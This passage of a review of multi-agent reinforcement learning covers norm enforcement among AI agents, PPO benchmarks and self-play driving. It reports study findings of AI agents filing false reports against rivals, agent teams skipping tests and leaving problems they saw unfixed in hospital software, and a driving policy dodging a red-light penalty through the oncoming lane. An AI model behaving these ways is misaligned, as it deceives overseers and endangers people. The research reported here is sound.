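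Of the recent studies, *NormGym* comes closest to testing the 2021 mechanism, but it covers only the learning half. Scripts control the other characters and the newcomer never punishes anyone, so no norm can form or change. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats the neglected skill as central. On its account, a sanction matters largely because everyone who hears of it learns what the group expects, and standard RL models have trouble learning this way.

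Other researchers have put language models in contribution games like the one with the pot. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the models could also join an institution that let them pay to punish others. Models built to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation, while more traditional ones did better. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the punishment a model received in one round barely predicted how much it punished others in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. These studies address the 2021 paper's question but don't test its mechanism, because the models don't learn a norm from a record of sanctions or earn a reward for punishing with the group.

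Public sanctions are also useful only if they are honest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents compete as marketers, chatbot services or fishing companies, and told them the rules in advance. Any agent could report another for breaking a rule, and in the simplest version a report removed its target at once. Half the agents came from models that the researchers had either trained on bad advice and insecure code or told to win at all costs. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad data filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to, and honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing setting, agents with the same training filed mostly accurate reports, because overfishing by others hurt them too.

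Ye and Steinhardt's best remedy scored each agent's reliability over time and penalized repeated false reports more heavily. For the same share of bad agents removed, it removed half as many good ones as the simple version. The agent in the 2021 paper lacks this protection because its classifier counts every zap equally, including those fired to win a berry. Ye and Steinhardt did not test that agent, but their results suggest that a shared database of honks would need some way to discount honks from drivers who honk at everyone.

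Some evidence shows agents correcting each other outside experiments. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examines a social network for AI agents and finds that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. *MoltNet* (2026) looks at communities on the same network that had received many automated posts. Of the 30 communities that discussed these posts, 21 produced at least one complaint. The models could have learned to complain from human text, so these observations don't show that the agents developed norms among themselves.

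A team whose members share a goal may still fail to correct its mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was impossible to meet the task's targets for both catching cases and keeping costs down. With Mythos Preview, software built by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the gap was only about 1 point.

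Agents in teams tested the finished system less often, and when they saw a problem they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for most of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of it on a second task, a news recommender. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. The most reliable fix was to appoint one safety lead and have the manager write a safety document. The study shares only its question with the 2021 paper, since nobody punished anyone and there was no norm to learn. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that agents will enforce a standard just because they all have it.

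### Learning how a city drives

Vinitsky has since returned to the idea of cars that learn local customs. An announcement from NYU Tandon, his engineering school, describes "Adapting to Partners Quickly and Safely in Unforeseen Situations", a project with Edward Hughes, a scientist at Google DeepMind, which funded it. The project uses meta-learning, which trains a system to learn quickly in new settings. The plan is to train agents among many synthetic driving styles. A car would start out as cautious as possible and become less cautious as it learned how people around it drive. The announcement includes no results.

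A separate study, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), gives some reason to think such adaptation can be fast. In it, a simulated car merged among a mix of aggressive and cautious drivers. After about ten small policy updates, the car did as well as a policy trained for that particular mix.

Neither project tests learning from public sanctions. The cars adapt to how others drive, but they have no record of whom those drivers punish. This may be safer, because in a city where drivers honk at anyone who stops for a pedestrian, a car that learned from the honks would learn not to stop. It could also learn this by watching other drivers, so the NYU project's cautious start and planned safety checks matter. The designers will have to set some limits that hold whatever the local norm is.

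## Simple algorithms, self-play and the direction of reinforcement learning

The cars on Interstate 24 learned with PPO and the norm-learning agents with A3C, both general-purpose RL algorithms. In 2021 many researchers doubted that PPO suited problems with several learners, mainly because it is "on-policy", meaning that it learns from experience the current policy has just collected and then discards it. "Off-policy" algorithms store old experience and train on it many times, so researchers expected them to need much less data. PPO had beaten the world champions at the computer game Dota 2, but only with a huge amount of hardware. Academic researchers mostly worked on off-policy methods, some designed for teams.

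But stored experience goes out of date when other agents are learning too, as in the earlier merging example.

### How PPO works

After collecting a batch of experience, PPO adjusts the policy to make good actions more likely. For each action it uses the ratio r, the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. It also uses the advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. Training increases the average of

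min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" moves r to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Suppose the old policy merged with probability 0.4 in some situation, and merging had an advantage of 1. An update that raises the probability to 0.6 makes r equal to 1.5. With ε at 0.2, the clipped ratio is 1.2, and PPO uses the smaller value, 1.2. Raising the probability to only 0.48 would have given the same value, so this action provides no incentive to raise it further. If merging had an advantage of −1, PPO would use −1.5 for the same change, because that is smaller than −1.2. PPO therefore limits the benefit of making a good action more likely but applies the full penalty for making a bad action more likely. Clipping removes much of the incentive for large policy changes, though they can still happen.

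The advantage depends on a second network, the critic, which predicts the total reward to expect. Agents don't need the critic after training, so it can use information they never get. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Suppose a team usually scores 20 when a certain player has a good hand and 10 when the hand is bad. A critic without access to the hand predicts 15. If the player does well with a bad hand and the team scores 12, the player's action appears 3 points worse than expected. A critic with access to the hand predicts 10, so the same action appears 2 points better than expected. The first critic's errors cancel out over enough games, but the player can learn from fewer games with the second.

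### The 2021 comparison

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested PPO with both kinds of critic, calling the version with the better-informed critic MAPPO and the other IPPO. They used simple tasks with moving particles, small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, football drills against scripted opponents, and Hanabi. They ran everything on a desktop machine with one graphics card.

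On the StarCraft maps, the main comparison was with QMix, an off-policy method that combines separate estimates for each agent into an estimate of the team's prospects. MAPPO won at least 95 percent of its games on 18 of the 23 maps, and QMix did so on 13. The gap was widest on a map where six units face eight. MAPPO won 88 percent of its games there, and QMix won 9 percent. Against RODE, a newer method, MAPPO did as well or better on 10 of 14 maps with the same amount of experience. In the football drills, MAPPO scored in 66 to 95 percent of attempts, while QMix never scored in much more than 16 percent.

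In two-player Hanabi, the methods all averaged about 24 points out of 25. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0, the best off-policy method 22.1 and IPPO 20.8, so the extra information given to MAPPO's critic seems to matter more in larger teams.

These results depended on settings that are unusual for a single learner. Yu and colleagues recommend training on each batch 5 or 10 times on hard tasks, where tens of times is common. They suspect that more passes change the agents too much at once, making it harder for them to learn alongside each other. Batches are also commonly split into 32 or 64 pieces, with a policy update after each. MAPPO did best on 22 of the 23 StarCraft maps with the batch left whole, and with four pieces it failed on every map in that test. They also recommend large batches, an ε below 0.2, and rescaling the critic's targets so that their size stays steady during training.

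### Did tuning decide the result?

If splitting a batch into four is enough to make PPO fail, a researcher who used the standard settings could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work for teams. Poor settings could also have held back the methods that PPO beat. Yu and colleagues tuned QMix themselves, searching as many settings as they did for PPO, but they took the results for RODE and both Hanabi competitors from earlier papers.

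In Hanabi, too, the ranking of methods depends on how they are compared. *The surprising effectiveness of PPO in cooperative multi-agent games* (Velu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a blog summary published twelve days before the TalkRL episode, reported that VDN, an off-policy method, beat MAPPO in the two-player game. VDN had the help of extra training tasks. The paper's current version leaves those tasks out for every method, and MAPPO comes out slightly ahead. The later comparison is more useful to someone choosing an algorithm, though someone who wants the best Hanabi player would learn more from the earlier one.

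Many of the tests were also too easy. QMix won at least 95 percent of its games on more than half of the StarCraft maps, so a better method could hardly score higher. The hardest maps do separate the methods, but results there can vary a lot between runs. On one of them, MAPPO's median win rate was 84 percent, with a standard deviation of 34 points. All the games were cooperative, and nearly all had interchangeable agents. The results are good evidence that new methods should have to beat a well-tuned PPO, which is roughly what Yu and colleagues claim, but they can't show that PPO is the best choice for teams in general.

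### Games with hidden information

Velu and colleagues named competitive games as a next step. Special algorithms seem more justified there, especially when players have hidden information or move at the same time. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock too often teaches the opponent to choose paper, which teaches the first player to choose scissors, and the two can cycle like this forever. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that train against a mixture of past opponents, or that minimize regret, which is how much a player lost by not choosing differently.

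In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, including Vinitsky and Bayen, tested whether these algorithms are better than PPO. They scored each policy by its exploitability, the average amount an opponent using the best counter-strategy could win from it. If a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. One who chooses rock 60 percent of the time and the others 20 percent each has an exploitability of 0.4, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins 60 percent of the games and loses 20 percent. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

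Exploitability is hard to compute for large games, so many earlier studies used tiny games or had the algorithms play each other. Head-to-head results can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The team wrote fast code for five games, each with millions of situations a player could face. One is Liar's Dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

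They tried 50 combinations of settings for each of seven algorithms on each game, running each combination three times, for a total of 5,250 training runs. They then ran the best five combinations for each algorithm and game ten more times from new random starts, which added 1,750 runs. PPO and two similar general-purpose algorithms did best and performed about equally well. Two of the four more specialized algorithms sometimes came close, and the other two mostly did badly.

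The comparison also depends on tuning. PPO's training can include a bonus for random choices, which helps in these games because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. The team started PPO and its two relatives from a bonus setting that one member had already found to work well in such games, while the specialized algorithms mostly started from their software's default settings. Because Rudolph and colleagues had predicted that the specialized algorithms would do worse, they ask readers to scrutinize the tuning. They also acknowledge that four of the five games are alike and that each run stopped at 10 million steps, even though early tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving at that point. Their results undermine the belief that PPO can't cope with hidden information, but are weaker evidence that PPO beats a specialized algorithm tuned by its own experts.

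Other work also supports this. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proved that one algorithm from PPO's broad family approaches an equilibrium of a slightly modified game. The guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka and Schmid) applied a generic training loop of this kind to a strategy game with hidden information, and the resulting agent reached first place among more than 5,000 players.

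### Learning to drive among copies

The agents in these competitive games learned through self-play, in which an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. In a game with a winner and a loser, an agent that beats ever better copies of itself is improving. Driving has no winner or loser, and the copies may settle on habits like the blinker code that worried Vinitsky.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tried it anyway in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, the Apple project that Vinitsky worked on. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network with six million parameters. Over a full training run they travel 1.6 billion km, which would take a single driver about 9,500 years. The run takes under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and costs less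 than $8,000 at the paper's upper estimate of $5 per million km.

The team used no recordings of human drivers. Besides the goal, lane and collision terms already described, the reward includes penalties for running red lights and harsh acceleration. Each agent gets its own random weights for these terms and observes its own weights but not the other agents'. Some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic, so every agent must learn to cope with all of these behaviors. In the Interconnects interview, Vinitsky said that crashed cars stop and block the road, so the others learn to drive around obstacles.

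The team trained with PPO, only adding a filter that discarded up to 80 percent of the experience because its advantage was close to zero. The advantage is often this small because most driving is uneventful and the critic predicts it well.

Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. Early in training only the cars on the right got through, but after about 90 million km all of them reliably did.

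The finished policy beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. The Waymax benchmark has 44,097 short scenes based on recorded traffic. The policy collided in 187 of them, and the team judged that only five of those collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a longer simulation, with every car set to put safety first, cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers.

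That comparison is weak evidence of how the policy would do on a real road, because all the other road users in the simulation were copies of it. The benchmarks don't show this conclusively either, since formulas or scripts control the other cars and no human reacts to the policy. In the 2025 Interconnects interview, Vinitsky cautioned that a simulator is an imperfect test of whether a policy drives as well as a person. He thought the policy might do fairly well on a real road, but only with a safety driver in the car.

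### Is self-play what makes it work?

Some later results suggest that self-play may deserve less of the credit. *CaRL* (2025) describes a driving policy also trained with PPO, but without self-play. On nuPlan, one of the three benchmarks, it scored 93.1 to Gigaflow's 93.8, with a thousandth as much experience. Its simulator is slower, so total computing was similar. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training one car alone with training it alongside up to ten copies. The copies didn't consistently help, even with twice as many training updates. But if the benchmarks contain no drivers who respond like people, they may miss the main benefit of practising with varied, unpredictable partners. *CaRL* itself describes self-play as promising for moving from simulation to real roads.

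Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, adapted the method to a real city with less success. They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. On the main CARLA benchmark, their two policies scored about 30, against 93 for Gigaflow. One avoided hitting other vehicles and pedestrians about as well as Gigaflow's policy but often missed turns or ran red lights. The simulator treats a red light as a line across the lane and penalizes the agent for crossing it, and the policy sometimes went round the line through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16 percent of the red-light violations the team inspected. The rest seemed to come from a difference between the simulator's rule and the benchmark's.

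Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 or 630 years of driving instead of 9,500. The low scores suggest that small details of the reward and the simulator matter a good deal, but with so many differences between the setups, they don't refute the original result.

Vinitsky's group has since returned to human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, including Vinitsky as last author, point out that Gigaflow needed nine separately tuned reward terms, an approach they call brittle and labor-intensive. Their reward is just 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road.

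They first train a network to imitate a small sample of human driving. Then they train a policy through self-play with PPO and penalize it for straying from the imitator. The penalty is

λ Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a))

averaged over the situations that the policy meets. Here τ(a) is the imitator's probability of action a, π(a) is the policy's, and λ sets the strength. Suppose the imitator gives way with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes. With λ at 1, a policy that gives way with probability 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.04, and one that does so with probability 0.1 incurs 1.76. The policy can still depart from human habits, but it needs a good reason.

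The team tested the policies in traffic replayed from recordings of human drivers. Pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data lowered that to 0.7 percent, and 30 hours lowered it no further. A policy trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 percent. However, adding the human data raised the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Replayed drivers can't brake or swerve in response to the car, so the test doesn't measure how people would react to it.

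Other work in 2026 addresses different gaps between the simulator and the road. Gigaflow's policy receives the positions of nearby cars directly, while a real car must work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduces a simulator that supplies simple images instead. PlusAI (2026), which develops automated trucks, says it trains its driving software through self-play, including on simulated highways with heavy trucks. This is at least a sign of commercial interest, although Vinitsky said in 2025 that most self-driving companies had moved to imitation and many had closed their RL teams, which he thought might be a mistake.

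### Vinitsky's views on where RL is heading

In an August 2021 blog summary, Velu, Vinitsky and their co-authors said only that methods like PPO could be a promising direction, and that they wanted a better theory of why PPO works with several agents. Vinitsky was much bolder in his 2025 Interconnects interview, where he said "Scaling works in RL" and saw no real barrier ahead.

Vinitsky used "scaling" mainly to mean collecting more experience, since a larger network takes longer to make each decision and so collects less in the same time. He said that every Gigaflow training run succeeded at that scale, which is unusual in reinforcement learning, where runs often fail. *CaRL* raises some doubt about how much experience is necessary, at least for a good benchmark score. Vinitsky called the need for a trillion samples a sign that agents explore inefficiently, and said he would like that number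 to fall.

Vinitsky expected RL to take over almost any task that people can simulate quickly and accurately. One example was writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Checking is slow, but the simulation matches reality exactly because the same checker determines whether a proof is correct. He was less confident about sciences such as fusion research, where a single detailed simulation can take months.

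Vinitsky thought the next bottleneck would be deciding what agents should do and how to reward them. He described a partial solution in which a language model writes several reward functions, a person ranks the behavior each one produces, and the model tries again. In a task to make a simulated robot jump like a human, the first reward always led to hopping on one leg. After a few rounds, the robot jumped with both legs. The method needs only about 50 human judgments. The Tartu policy that drove around the red-light line suggests he was right about the bottleneck.

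Vinitsky said in 2025 that RL for language models was "going to work" wherever a program can check the answer. That prediction has held up, and later that year *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) described such training as a proven way to improve reasoning.

He was more cautious about self-play between language models. He was excited about models learning a new task together, but found it "a little weirder" when they only refine what they already know. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) gives some support to his caution. It covers systems in which one model generates problems and another solves them, and reports that training collapses by default if nothing filters the problems or ties the reward to reality. *SPIRAL*, which reports gains in reasoning, avoids part of this difficulty by having models play games against improving versions of themselves. The rules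 of each game determine the winner, so the reward doesn't depend on a model's evaluation of its own output.
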